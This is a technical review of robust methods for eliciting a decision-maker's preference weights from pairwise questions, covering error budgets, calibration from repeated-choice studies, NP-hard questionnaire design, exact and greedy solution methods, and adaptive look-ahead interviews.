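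When the adviser asks its questions one at a time, the budget after k answers uses √k in place of √K, so it grows during the interview. As a result, an answer in favour of an option can lower that option's guaranteed utility. With σ = 0.1, the budget after one answer is 0.18, and "A over B" leaves A with a guaranteed utility of 0.41. Suppose the official then says "A over C", which only confirms that w is at least 0.1. The budget rises to 0.26 and A's guarantee falls to 0.37. Worst-case regret can also rise, as it did in the housing data with σ = 0.05, from 0.61 after three questions to 0.66 after seven. Neither can happen with a fixed budget, because another answer can only remove vectors. If the number of questions is set at ten in advance, the adviser could use the ten-question budget from the start, though it would then choose its early questions with a larger allowance than those answers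 need.

### Does the rule bound the right quantity?

The following check is not in the paper. The rule limits a sum of signed errors, in which a shock in favour of one option can cancel a shock in favour of another, but the model's budget applies to slacks, which are never negative and so cannot cancel. This could make the rule's allowance too small. However, an answer needs slack only if the shock reverses it, which could make the allowance too large.

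Let d be the amount by which the official truly prefers one of the two options. The shocks reverse her answer with probability Φ(−d/(σ√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the true vector then needs a slack of d. The average slack per question is therefore

d · Φ(−d/(σ√2)).

The average slack is small for close comparisons, where a reversal needs little slack, and for lopsided ones, where reversals are rare. It is largest, at about 0.24σ, when d is about 1.06σ and the respondent answers wrongly 23 per cent of the time.

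Ten questions thus need an allowance of at most 2.4σ on average, while the rule gives 5.7σ. An adviser that wants a guarantee needs more than the average, but this margin is wide enough to keep the true vector in the set at least 94 per cent of the time if all ten comparisons have the same gap d, whatever its size. The rule is very generous for lopsided comparisons, since ten questions with a gap of 3σ need only about 0.5σ on average.

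The rule is less reliable for long questionnaires, because the slack needed can grow in proportion to K while the budget grows only with √K. Near K = 57, the average slack needed for the least favourable gap equals the whole budget, so the set would lose the true vector about half the time. If the questions are all similarly close comparisons, the rule can fall short of its 90 per cent at about 20 questions. A good adviser ends up asking close comparisons, because once the set is small, only options of nearly equal value can still divide it. The weakness in the argument does little harm in an interview of ten questions, but the rule would need changing before it was used for fifty.

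### What happens when σ is wrong

The adviser also has to know σ. Vayanos and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving the simulated officials a different σ from the one used to set the budget. The table shows the average change in three measures. True regret is what the simulated official actually loses, and true rank is where the recommended policy falls in her own ranking of the 25.

| Questions | Change in worst-case regret | Change in worst-case true regret | Change in worst-case true rank |
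|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 0.03 | 0.03 | 2.44 places |
| Online | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.48 places |

They conclude that the method is quite robust to the choice of Γ, but their test was very narrow. They assumed a σ of 0, 0.025 or 0.05, and the true value was never more than 0.005 away. With an estimate of σ this precise, choosing Γ would hardly be a problem. A more worrying case is an adviser set to a σ of 0.025 when the true value is 0.1, which makes its budget a quarter of what the rule requires.

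The online figure of 0.00 also gives limited reassurance. For a given assumed σ, worst-case regret was almost always the same whatever the true σ was, presumably because the adviser calculates it from the assumed budget. An adviser with the wrong σ will still calculate an equally strong guarantee. True regret is the better measure, and it changed little, though within the same narrow range.

Some individual offline results vary much more than the averages. With five questions and an assumed σ of 0.025, the worst true rank was 8 when the assumption was right and 20 when the true σ was 0.02. Smaller errors than expected should not make the advice so much worse. The worst case probably varies widely because it is taken over a limited number of simulated officials. If so, an average change of two or three places doesn't mean much either.

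### How often people change their answers

σ has to be estimated from real people's answers, and the most direct evidence is how often someone answers the same question differently. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session repeated the same six pairs, with the order of patients and features shuffled. In the larger of their two studies, the 52 people analysed gave their own usual answer at least 99 per cent of the time on three easy pairs, and 86 to 88 per cent of the time on three pairs that divided the participants. Only five people never changed an answer to any of the six pairs.

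*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar study with 404 people over three to five sessions. Participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the pair, and did so more often when the pair involved more trade-offs.

Going by Boerstler and colleagues' numbers, people shown a hard moral pair twice would give the same answer both times about 80 per cent of the time, which is within the 75 to 85 per cent that Chen and Liu cite for gambles. An official who sees each pair only once may be less reliable, because Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024) found in two experiments on risky choices that people became more consistent as the same choices were repeated.

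These rates don't determine σ, because they also depend on how close the options were. If a person answers against her true preference 13 per cent of the time, σ is about 0.63 times the gap in value between the options. If the gap on a hard pair is 0.1, σ is about 0.06 and the ten-question budget is 0.36. If the gap is 0.02, the budget is only 0.07. To calibrate Γ, an adviser therefore needs an estimate of the weights as well as repeated questions.

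Chen and Liu estimate the utility function and the size of the error, σ, together, choosing the values that make the observed answers most likely. Their bound on the estimation error shrinks in proportion to √(N/K), where N is the number of points at which they estimate the utility curve and K is the number of answers. An adviser with 17 unknown weights and ten answers has too little data for this approach. If some weight vector fits all ten answers, the method will estimate σ as 0, even if the official is quite error-prone. A pilot study with many more questions would give a better estimate of σ.

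### Are the errors small random shocks?

The shock model fits fairly well when people are attentive and understand the choice. Boerstler and colleagues fitted weights to each participant's answers and found that, on the hard pairs, answers were more stable when the fitted values of the two patients were further apart (a correlation of 0.43). Accidental answers seem to have been rare. After each choice, a window told participants which patient was about to get the kidney and let them go back, which they did in under 2 per cent of trials.

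The easy pairs also show that people rarely guessed. Someone who guesses is wrong half the time even on an easy question, so an instability of at most 1 per cent means that no more than about 2 per cent of the answers were guesses. At that rate, ten easy questions would produce at least one large error about 10 per cent of the time. The normal distribution gives such errors almost no probability, so this risk adds to the 10 per cent that the rule already accepts.

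However, both studies removed inattentive participants. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, 183 of the 1,410 participants (13 per cent) failed an attention check. An official with a professional stake in the policy will probably be more attentive than a paid survey participant, but an adviser that polls the public should allow for more large errors than these results suggest.

A single σ is also too simple. On the hard pairs, individual stability ranged from 100 per cent down to 50 per cent, no better than tossing a coin. A budget based on the average would be too large for some people and much too small for others. Some changes of answer may reflect indifference rather than error, which Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) set out to test with 15 repeated menus of lotteries in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*. An indifferent official may pick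 either option, but neither answer uses any of the budget because the gap is 0.

The bigger difficulty is that people's weights sometimes change. When Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session, the models for the same person agreed less as the time between sessions grew. The correlation was weak (−0.12), but independent shocks would produce none. Some participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. Interviews on the same kind of decision, reported in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), show how such changes happen. Four participants changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant while explaining their reasons. One had said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't matter, then began to use it as a sign of quality of life.

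A change like that affects every comparison in which the feature differs. The errors then tend to point in the same direction and add up in proportion to K, so the rule's √K no longer holds. It is also unclear which vector the budget should protect. Keswani and colleagues distinguish changes that reflect better-considered values from those caused by tiredness or inattention, and they argue that choices alone can't separate the two. Asking the official why she changed her mind might resolve this, but a larger Γ doesn't.

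Since nobody knows σ well, the adviser can also calculate how large Γ would have to be before its recommendation changed. Suppose it can recommend A, B or C, where C is worth 0.1 whatever w is, and the official has said "A over B". A remains the best choice until Γ exceeds 0.8 under the max-min rule, or 0.9 under the regret rule. A rough Γ is therefore enough to choose A, though the adviser needs an accurate one to say how good A is guaranteed to be. If the options were closer in value, the threshold would be lower, and the adviser should tell the official so.

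### When no weights fit the answers

You can sometimes tell that the budget is too small because the set of weights that fit the answers becomes empty. Vayanos and colleagues show that the adviser can ignore this possibility when planning its questions, since an adversary gains nothing by giving answers that no weights fit, though real officials may still give such answers.

The adviser can then calculate the smallest budget that some set of weights satisfies, by minimising the total slack under the same linear conditions. For the earlier pair of conflicting answers, "A over B" and "D over A", that minimum is 0.2. Under the rule for two questions and p = 90 per cent, this corresponds to a σ of about 0.08, which is good reason to doubt an assumed σ of 0.025.

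It should not adopt the minimum budget, though, because that leaves only w = 0.5 and assumes that her answers contain as little error as possible. *Over precise predictions cannot identify good choice models* (2022) reports an experiment that shows the risk of fitting answers so closely. For gambles whose odds were described to them, standard choice models matched people's choices more closely than people matched their own earlier choices, yet the models predicted the same people's choices in other sessions poorly.

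A better first step is to show the official the conflicting answers and ask again. If she had misread the table and now says "B over A", the adviser must replace her earlier answer with the new one. If all three answers are kept, the smallest workable budget is still 0.2 and still puts w at 0.5, although her true weight is 0.25. Without the mistaken answer, the other two are consistent and limit w to at most 0.3. If she stands by both original answers, the adviser should suspect that a weighted sum doesn't describe her preferences, or that the options differ in some way the attributes leave out.

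### Asking how strongly she feels

The adviser could learn more from each answer by asking how strongly the official prefers one option to the other. If she says that A is worth at least m more to her than B, the condition becomes u·(A − B) ≥ m − ε, where ε is the slack. With m = 0.2 and Γ = 0.14, w must be at least 0.53, compared with 0.43 if she says only that she prefers A.

Asking about strength helps in this example only if any loss of accuracy on the harder question raises Γ by less than m. Over ten questions, an increase in σ from 0.025 to 0.06 would cancel the gain. Some increase is likely, because questions about strength tend to produce more errors, though Vayanos and colleagues don't say how many more. The official would also need a sense of what 0.2 units of utility means, which is close to the task that pairwise questions were meant to spare her.

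In a coarser version that avoids the units, the official says only whether her preference is slight or strong, and the adviser allows less slack on strong answers, since a small shock is unlikely to have reversed them. Response time might serve the same purpose without an extra question. On the hard pairs in Boerstler and colleagues' study, answers that departed from a person's usual choice took 11 to 14 seconds on average, compared with 9 to 10 for the rest. That difference is too small to identify individual errors, but it could justify a little more slack on slow answers. Neither signal helps with a misread table, because an official who has mixed up two columns may answer quickly and report a strong preference.

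## How are questions chosen when all must be fixed in advance?

Some questionnaires must be final before anyone answers them, such as printed surveys or those in controlled studies where everyone must get the same questions so that researchers can compare the answers. Vayanos and colleagues advise asking questions one at a time wherever possible, but they treat choosing a fixed questionnaire as the basic problem, and their interview method solves a small version of it before every question.

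### Four layers of choice

The adviser wants the questionnaire that gives the best guarantee however the official answers. Under the max-min rule, its problem is

max over questions [ min over answers [ max over x in R [ min over u in U_Γ of u·x ] ] ],

where U_Γ is the set of utility vectors that fit the answers within the inconsistency budget.

The layers follow the order of events. The adviser commits to K questions, and an imagined adversary gives the answers that help the adviser least. The adviser uses those answers to pick an option, and the adversary then picks the worst weights for that option that the answers still allow. A questionnaire does at least as well with a real official as against this adversary, as long as Γ covers her errors.

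Suppose the adviser can recommend only A, worth w, or B, worth 1 − w. It can also ask about C, which is always worth 0.1. It can ask only one question, and the official answers without error.

| Question | Guarantee if she picks the first option | Guarantee if she picks the second | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B? | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A or C? | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B or C? | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

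"A or B?" is the best question because both answers help equally. "A or C?" would be very useful if she picked C, because w would then be at most 0.1 and B would guarantee 0.9. But the adversary picks A, which leaves the adviser with a guarantee of 0.1.

The adviser learns only what it asks about, which researchers call decision-dependent information discovery. In many other planning problems, the planner learns the unknown quantities without having to ask, as a shop learns next month's demand. Having to ask complicates the mathematics because the questions, chosen in the outermost layer, change the set of weights in the innermost one.

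### Why the adviser can ignore ties

Each question has three possible answers, so ten questions have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 answer patterns. Vayanos and colleagues show that the adviser can plan as if the official never said she was indifferent, which leaves 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns. Any weights that fit an "indifferent" answer also fit "first", so the adversary would only narrow its choice of weights by answering "indifferent". A real official may still say she is indifferent, and the adviser should then use the narrower set of weights.

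The same result justifies the non-strict inequalities used so far. A strict preference excludes the boundary of the half-space, where the worst weights often lie, so a minimum may not exist. Including the boundary usually doesn't change the worst-case value, because the values just inside it get arbitrarily close to the value on it.

The exception arises when Γ is 0 and only exact equality can reconcile the answers. For example, equal weights satisfy the cycle of answers about X, Y and Z only in the loose version. This doesn't help the adversary, who could already leave the same equal weights by answering "indifferent" three times.

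### Why a questionnaire is hard to evaluate

Even when the questions are fixed, it can be hard to find the worst answers to them. Vayanos and colleagues prove that evaluating a questionnaire is NP-hard, even if the adviser can recommend only two options. No known method solves an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The proof uses a questionnaire to encode the partition problem, which is to decide whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same total.

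For example, the list 3, 1, 2, 2 adds up to 8. The agent has one unknown weight between 0 and 1 for each number, plus another weight fixed at 0.5. Each question reveals whether one of the unknown weights is above or below 0.5. Let S be the total of the numbers whose weights are above 0.5. The proof constructs two options, one that guarantees S − 4 and one that guarantees 4 − S. The adviser recommends the better one, which guarantees the distance between S and 4.

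The adversary wants that distance to be 0, which it can achieve by placing the weights for 3 and 1 above 0.5 and the other two below. With the list 5, 1, 1, 1, the smallest distance it can reach is 1. So a fast way to evaluate every such questionnaire would also solve every partition problem.

Each number in the list uses one question, so the proof concerns long questionnaires. With ten questions, a computer can search the 1,024 patterns, and evaluating a random set of ten took about three seconds on average in the experiments. The number of possible questionnaires is a bigger obstacle, because the 300 pairs that 25 policies form give about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ sets of ten questions. Evaluating them all at three seconds each would take about 130 billion years.

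All this assumes the adviser recommends from a list of separate options. If it could recommend any mixture of them, no question could improve the guarantee, so the max-min problem would be easy.

### From four layers to one program

To avoid trying every questionnaire, Vayanos and colleagues turn the four layers into a single maximisation that standard software can solve. The adviser begins by preparing one recommendation for each answer pattern, like the key at the back of a magazine quiz. Ten questions need a key with 1,024 entries. Writing the key in advance loses nothing, because each entry applies only to its own pattern. The adviser now picks the questions and the key together, and the adversary responds once, with a pattern and a set of weights. In symbols, the adviser makes a number τ as large as possible while ensuring that

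min over u in U_Γ(s) of u·xˢ ≥ τ for every answer pattern s,

where xˢ is the key's entry for pattern s, and U_Γ(s) contains the weights that fit it.

Each condition still contains a minimum over infinitely many weight vectors, which linear programming duality removes. It works by adding up known inequalities to prove a lower limit on an option's value. After "A over B", the adviser knows that u₁ − u₂ ≥ −ε, where ε is the slack, and that u₁ + u₂ ≥ 1. Adding half of each gives u₁ ≥ 1/2 − ε/2. If ε is at most 0.2, option A is worth at least 0.4, the same guaranteed value as before.

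In general, the adviser gives answer k a multiplier αₖ ≥ 0 and gives the original inequalities, Bu ≥ b, a list of multipliers β ≥ 0. The multiplied inequalities have to add up to the recommended option:

s₁α₁(x¹ − y¹) + … + s_Kα_K(x^K − y^K) + Bᵀβ = xˢ.

Here sₖ is 1 if the pattern has "first" as answer k and −1 if it has "second", and Bᵀ is the matrix B with its rows and columns swapped. These multipliers prove that xˢ is worth at least

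b·β − Γλ, where λ is the largest of the αₖ.

Any multipliers that satisfy the equation give a valid lower bound, and the best ones give the exact minimum. The adviser can therefore replace "the minimum is at least τ" with "some multipliers prove a value of at least τ", and search for the multipliers, the questions and the key together. The term Γλ also shows that the adversary uses its whole error budget on the answer that the proof relies on most.

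The options xᵏ and yᵏ in the equation are themselves choices. For each question, the program has one yes-or-no variable for every option that could come first and another for every option that could come second. Ten questions about 25 options need 2 × 25 × 10 = 500 of these variables. The equation multiplies each of them by a multiplier α, which a linear program doesn't allow. A standard device replaces the product of v, which is 0 or 1, and α with a new variable z that must satisfy

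0 ≤ z ≤ Mv, z ≤ α and z ≥ α − M(1 − v),

where M is a large constant. If v is 1, these conditions force z to equal α, and if v is 0, they force z to equal 0.

The result is a mixed-binary linear program, in which some variables are yes-or-no, the rest are ordinary numbers, and every condition is linear. It is an exact restatement of the original problem, but very large. Each extra question doubles the number of answer patterns, and each pattern needs its own multipliers and products, so ten questions about 25 options require 512,000 products.

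### Adding only the answer patterns that matter

Most answer patterns don't affect the result, because some other pattern is worse for the adviser. Column-and-constraint generation therefore starts with few patterns, or none, and adds more as needed. It is named for adding both new variables, which are the columns of the program, and new constraints.

The method alternates between two programs. The main program finds the best questionnaire against the patterns collected so far. Its value, τ, is usually too high, because the adversary can choose only from those patterns. The checking program then searches all the patterns for the one that leaves this questionnaire with the lowest guarantee, θ, which is the questionnaire's true value. If θ is lower than τ, the method adds this pattern to the main program, with its own recommendation and multipliers, and repeats. It stops when the two values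 are close enough, within 0.001 in the experiments. It must stop eventually, since the number of patterns is finite.

Suppose the method starts with "A or C?" in the one-question example. The worst answer is the first option, A, which leaves a guarantee of 0.1. The method adds the pattern "first" and solves the main program again. Now "A or B?" is best, because A guarantees 0.5 if the official picks the first option. The check shows that the other answer also leaves a guarantee of 0.5, so the method stops after adding only one of the two patterns.

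Vayanos and colleagues also add constraints that allow only one order for each set of questions, since the same ten questions can appear in 10! = 3,628,800 equally good orders. Further constraints forbid asking the same question twice, because they argue that a repeat has no benefit. This is true if Γ is 0, but a repeat can help if Γ is positive. Suppose Γ is 0.2 and the adviser can recommend either A or an option that scores 0.2 on efficiency and 0.9 on fairness. Asking "A or B?" once guarantees 0.40. Asking it twice with the same budget guarantees 0.45, because any disagreement then counts double. The loss from forbidding repeats is probably small, since a different second question will often help about as much.

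### The regret version

Under the regret rule, the adviser minimises regret and the adversary, who also picks the rival option, maximises it. For every answer pattern and every rival, the adviser must show that the rival is worth at most τ more than the recommended option. With ten questions and 25 options, this takes 1,024 × 25 = 25,600 sets of multipliers, compared with 1,024 under max-min.

Column-and-constraint generation works here too, and evaluating a questionnaire is again NP-hard, even with only two options to recommend. However, the regret version requires a list of recommendations short enough to go through one by one. Without column-and-constraint generation, the max-min program can also handle recommendations defined by constraints, such as all the routes through a road network.

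The two rules can favour different questions. In a test with ten options, Vayanos and colleagues allowed an hour to search for questions under each rule. On scales from 0 to 1, the questions chosen for regret left a lower average worst-case regret than those chosen for max-min (0.53 against 0.58), but guaranteed less utility (0.75 against 0.84). An adviser should therefore choose a rule before it writes the questionnaire.

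### A shortcut and what it costs

The exact method is too slow for large problems, so Vayanos and colleagues use a greedy method in most of their experiments. It finds the best single question, keeps it, then finds the best question to add, and so on. The adviser sees no answers during this process, so it must evaluate each new question against every possible pattern of answers to the earlier ones.

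With the shortcut, choosing one question took an average of 35 seconds, and choosing ten took 8,121 seconds, or about two and a quarter hours. The averages are over randomly generated data sets of several sizes, run on a modest machine with two processor cores and 8 GB of memory.

A separate test compared the shortcut with exact solutions, using options with ten attributes and answers with no errors. The table shows the eight cases that an exact method solved within the three-hour limit. Guarantees are worst-case utilities, normalized so that 0 is the value with no questions and 1 is the value when the utility vector is known.

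| Options | Questions | Best guarantee | Shortcut's guarantee | Plain program (seconds) | Column-and-constraint generation (seconds) | Shortcut (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.932 | 0.932 | 623 | 5.5 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.978 | 0.932 | 6,095 | 11 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.978 | 0.972 | over 3 hours | 41 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 | over 3 hours | 0.9 | 4.2 |
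| 10 | 2 | 0.780 | 0.780 | 2.7 | 5.5 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.879 | 0.783 | over 3 hours | 6,054 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.646 | 0.646 | 334 | 338 | 5.2 |

Vayanos and colleagues report that column-and-constraint generation and the constraints on order together made the exact method 135 times faster on average, across the five cases that the plain program solved. The method was about 114 times faster in one case and 564 times faster in another, but no faster in the other three. With ten options and four questions, column-and-constraint generation made the program slower. With only the constraints on order, the program took 1,142 seconds, less than a fifth of the time it took with both.

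They also describe the shortcut as near-optimal because its guarantee was on average only 2.03 per cent below the best. This average also makes the shortcut look better than it is. The shortcut found a best questionnaire in five of the eight cases, but three of those involved only two questions, and another used ten questions for five options, which form only ten pairs, so there was nothing to choose. With ten options and four questions, the shortcut reached 0.783 and the best questionnaire 0.879, a gap of 10.9 per cent. The shortcut needed eight questions to reach 0.879, twice as many, which is a serious drawback if the official will answer only about ten.

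The shortcut can fail because the best single question may not belong to the best pair. Suppose the adviser wants low regret and can recommend A, B or E, where E scores 0.6 on both attributes. Without any questions, it recommends E, with a regret of 0.4. The best single question, "A or B?", reduces regret to 0.1. The shortcut keeps this question, and neither remaining question then helps, because each narrows w further on only one side of 0.5 and the adversary can choose the other side, where the regret is still 0.1. The best pair is "A or E?" and "B or E?", which together reveal the best option and reduce regret to 0. The shortcut never starts with either of these questions because each alone leaves a regret of 0.2.

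It is unclear how much the shortcut loses on the housing study's ten questions about 25 policies, because no exact method finished in time even for four questions about 20 options. For ten questions about 20 options, the shortcut reached 0.812, so the best questionnaire could be up to 0.188 better.

An adviser preparing a printed survey could reduce this uncertainty by running the exact method for days, since nobody is waiting for the next question. If the run had to stop early, the latest τ would still be an upper limit on what any questionnaire can guarantee. The difference between τ and the shortcut's guarantee would be the most that a better questionnaire could improve the guarantee.

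### Newer exact methods

Vayanos and colleagues released their method as a technical report in February 2020, and the paper archive Optimization Online lists no journal version. Later work on exact methods has focused on a related problem, in which a planner decides which unknown numbers to observe before acting, such as the costs of a few items before choosing which to buy.

Vayanos, Georghiou and Yu give a general framework for such problems in *Robust Optimization with Decision-Dependent Information Discovery* (2020, published in *Management Science* in 2026). Its central condition is that the later decision can't depend on any number the planner chose not to observe. They solve these problems approximately by preparing a few candidate decisions in advance and using the best one after the observations are made.

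Paradiso, Georghiou and colleagues (2022) offer an exact alternative in *Exact and Approximate Schemes for Robust Optimization Problems*, which breaks the problem into nested parts. On difficult routing problems, their exact method sometimes beat the approximation, though a strengthened version of the approximation still gave good solutions in larger cases. Omer, Poss and Rougier (2024), in *Combinatorial Robust Optimization with Decision-Dependent Information Discovery and Polyhedral Uncertainty*, write the whole problem as one mixed-integer program. The program stays compact if the uncertainty set needs only a fixed number of constraints beyond upper and lower bounds on each number. Chen, German and colleagues (2026), in *Robust decision-dependent information discovery is harder than robust optimization*, report that this formulation made it possible to solve larger problems exactly.

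Chen and colleagues also prove that choosing what to observe is NP-complete even when the planner's later task is only to pick two items from a list at the lowest total cost. The problem becomes easy if all the costs can rise by the same amount. At least one best set of observations then consists of items that are next to each other when ranked by cost, so the planner has to compare at most as many sets as there are items.

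In their problem, evaluating a given set of observations is easy whenever the later task is easy. With pairwise questions, even the evaluation is hard, because the answers form separate patterns that one has to search. An observed cost can instead take any value in a range, so a linear program can find the worst readings. A pairwise answer also reveals only which side of a boundary the weights are on, not the value of any weight.

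The newer methods therefore don't apply directly to pairwise questionnaires. They are closer to an interview in which the official rates one policy at a time. Vayanos, Georghiou and Yu studied such questions for the US kidney allocation system, with the user rating how much they like a single policy from 0 to 1.

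## How are questions chosen when each can depend on earlier answers?

An on-screen adviser can wait for each answer before choosing the next question. This gives it more freedom than a printed questionnaire has, but finding the best interview is even harder than finding the best questionnaire.

### A plan for every answer

Under the max-min rule, the online problem is

max over question 1 [ min over answer 1 [ max over question 2 [ min over answer 2 [ … max over x in R [ min over u in U_Γ of u·x ] … ] ] ] ].

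In the online problem, the adviser and the adversary take turns, so the adversary has to answer each question before the adviser picks the next. In the offline problem, the adversary sees all K questions before it gives any answer. Taking turns can't leave the adviser worse off, because it could always ignore the answers and follow a fixed list.

A full solution specifies what to ask after every possible sequence of answers. A ten-question interview needs one first question, two possible second questions, four possible third questions and so on, for a total of 1,023, although the official will see only ten of them. With 300 pairs to choose from, the number of possible plans has more than 2,500 digits. The exact program for a fixed questionnaire needed 500 yes-or-no variables for ten questions about 25 options, and the same approach to an interview would need 51,150. Vayanos and colleagues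 describe the online problem as significantly harder than the offline one and use an approximation.

### Looking one question ahead

Their method, one-step look-ahead, picks each question as if it were the last before the recommendation. To choose question k, the adviser does the following:

1. It sets the inconsistency budget to Γ(k), the allowance for k answers.
2. It goes through every pair of options. For each pair, it supposes that the official picks the first option, adds that answer to her earlier ones, and finds the recommendation with the highest guaranteed utility. It then does the same for the second option. The lower of the two guarantees is the question's score.
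3. It asks the question with the highest score and records her real answer.
4. It returns to step 1 for question k + 1 or, after the last question, recommends the option with the highest guaranteed utility.

In symbols, the score of a question is

min over answer s [ max over x in R [ min over u in U_Γ(k)(s) of u·x ] ],

where U_Γ(k)(s) contains the weights that fit the earlier answers and s within the budget Γ(k). Under the regret rule, the adviser asks the question whose worse answer leaves the smallest worst-case regret.

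For 25 policies, checking every case separately would mean solving 300 pairs × 2 answers × 25 policies = 15,000 small linear programs per question, or nine million when looking two questions ahead. Vayanos and colleagues report that their method finds each question in under a second. However, an interview's first question is the same problem as a one-question questionnaire, which took 35 seconds on average in their offline tests.

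The earlier example with options A, B and E shows the benefit of waiting for answers. A is worth w, B is worth 1 − w, E is worth 0.6 whatever w is, and the adviser wants low regret. Using look-ahead, the adviser first asks "A or B?", the question after which the offline shortcut got stuck at a regret of 0.1. In an interview, the adviser knows from the answer which half of the interval w is in. If the official picked A, the adviser next asks "A or E?", and if she picked B, the adviser asks "B or E?", which reduces regret to 0 in either case.

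Look-ahead also suits people who may stop early. The adviser treats every question as the last, so it always has a recommendation and a guarantee for it. However, it can overlook a question that is useful only in combination with a later one, and sometimes no single question improves the guarantee.

### Shrinking the set whatever the decision

Most other methods choose questions that shrink the uncertainty set as fast as possible, without considering which options the adviser can recommend. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* calls the method of Vayanos and colleagues "objective-oriented" because it chooses questions to serve a particular decision.

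The difference can matter even with one unknown weight. Suppose the adviser can recommend A or a new option F, which is worth 0.9 whatever w is. It would initially recommend F, with a regret of 0.1. "A or B?" cuts the set in half, but if the official picks A, w could still be on either side of 0.9 and the regret is still 0.1. "A or F?" cuts the set very unevenly, at w = 0.9, but reduces regret to 0 whatever she answers. A rule based only on the size of the set would select "A or B?".

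*Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Simester, 2004) presents a well-known rule of this kind for conjoint analysis, a survey technique that market researchers use to estimate how much customers value each product feature. The rule tries to cut the set through its middle and across its longest direction.

Its middle point is the analytic centre, an idea the paper credits to Robert Freund. At any point inside the set, the two sides of each defining inequality differ by some amount, and the analytic centre is the point where the product of these amounts is largest. With w between 0 and 1, that product is w(1 − w), so the centre is at 0.5. The answer "A over B" adds a third factor, 2w − 1, and moves the centre to about 0.79. This is a little past the midpoint of the remaining interval because the original limit, w ≥ 0, still contributes the factor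 w.

The adviser next fits an ellipsoid around the centre to approximate the shape of the set. The ellipsoid's longest axis shows the direction in which the weights are most uncertain, and it meets the boundary of the set at two points, v₁ and v₂. One can think of these as two imaginary customers with very different tastes. The adviser designs a favourite product for each:

first option: the x that maximises v₁·x, subject to c·x ≤ D
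second option: the x that maximises v₂·x, subject to c·x ≤ D

Here c is the centre and D is a cap. The adviser draws D at random and redraws it until the two products differ. Without the cap, both customers might choose a product with every desirable feature. In the two-attribute example, v₁ is w = 1 and v₂ is w = 0. If each attribute must be 0 or 1 and D is between 0.5 and 1, the two favourites are A and B, so the first question is "A or B?".

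The cap tends to make the two products about equally attractive at the centre, so the cut passes close to it. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, point out that the cut may not be perpendicular to the longest axis, because the difference between the two products may not point along that axis. Successive cuts can be nearly parallel, and there is no proof that the set will shrink to a single point, although Wei, Liu and Xu say the method works very well in practice.

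The rule also relies on the adviser being free to design the products it asks about. If it can ask only about 25 existing policies, there may be no pair close to the desired cut.

### Choosing questions when answers may be wrong

Later versions still aim for a balanced cut but allow for mistaken answers. Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007) look for questions that divide each polyhedron in their weighted mixture about equally. Their version can also start from prior information about the weights, whereas the original method implicitly treats all weights in the set as equally likely. An adviser that had already interviewed several officials could start the next interview from those officials' weights.

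Bertsimas and O'Hair build the geometric criteria into a mixed-integer program whose binary variables let the adviser reverse a limited number of answers. According to Wei and colleagues, this keeps the questions informative even if some past answers were wrong. The method then recommends the option with the best worst case, which is a different aim from the one it uses to choose questions.

Sauré and Vielma's *Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (2019) replaces the polyhedron with a multivariate normal distribution over the weights. After each answer, the adviser updates the distribution with Bayes' rule and approximates the result by another normal distribution. The region of likely weights is therefore always an ellipsoid, and the adviser looks for the question that will make its expected volume smallest. But a long, thin ellipsoid can have a small volume while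 one important trade-off is still very uncertain.

Vayanos and colleagues argue that all these methods can lead to poor recommendations because they separate asking from recommending. This criticism is fair if the adviser has one decision to make. Market research often has a different purpose, since a firm may want to know what customers value before it has designed the products.

### Comparing the recommendation with its worst rival

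Boutilier, Viappiani and others developed the minimax-regret approach in AI, which focuses on the decision. Vayanos and colleagues note that questions in this work are usually chosen by heuristics, and that Boutilier and colleagues (2006) focused on questions about gambles.

One heuristic, often called the current solution strategy, takes the next question from the regret calculation, so the adviser doesn't have to search through 300 pairs. To find the worst-case regret of its current recommendation x, the adviser has already identified the rival x′ and the weights u for which the loss u·x′ − u·x is greatest. It asks the official to compare x with x′. If she picks x and makes no error, those weights can't be hers, so the adviser can discard them. If she picks x′, the adviser knows that x isn't her best option and can usually find a better recommendation.

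In the A, B and E example, the adviser starts by recommending E, whose greatest regret is against A or B. If it asks "A or E?" and the official picks A, the adviser is finished after one question. If she picks E, the recommendation changes to B with a regret of 0.2, and asking "B or E?" can then settle which option to recommend. Look-ahead guarantees a regret of 0.1 after the first question but always needs a second to reach 0. The heuristic therefore has a slightly higher worst-case regret after one question but sometimes finishes sooner.

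Errors limit how far this method can reduce worst-case regret. With an inconsistency budget of Γ, the official's answer that they prefer the recommendation x to x′ implies only that u·x′ − u·x is at most Γ. Once worst-case regret has fallen to Γ, that answer may not rule out the weights that produce it. The adviser would then need to ask a different question or repeat the same one.

### Questions about curved utilities

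The adviser can choose questions in a similar way when the unknown is a curve of utility over money. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* approximates the curve by straight segments. The unknowns are then a list of numbers, like the weights on attributes, that give the increase in utility from each breakpoint to the next. The adviser can find the analytic centre and longest axis as before, then turn the cut into a choice between a lottery and a sure amount. Each new amount becomes another breakpoint, which improves the approximation.

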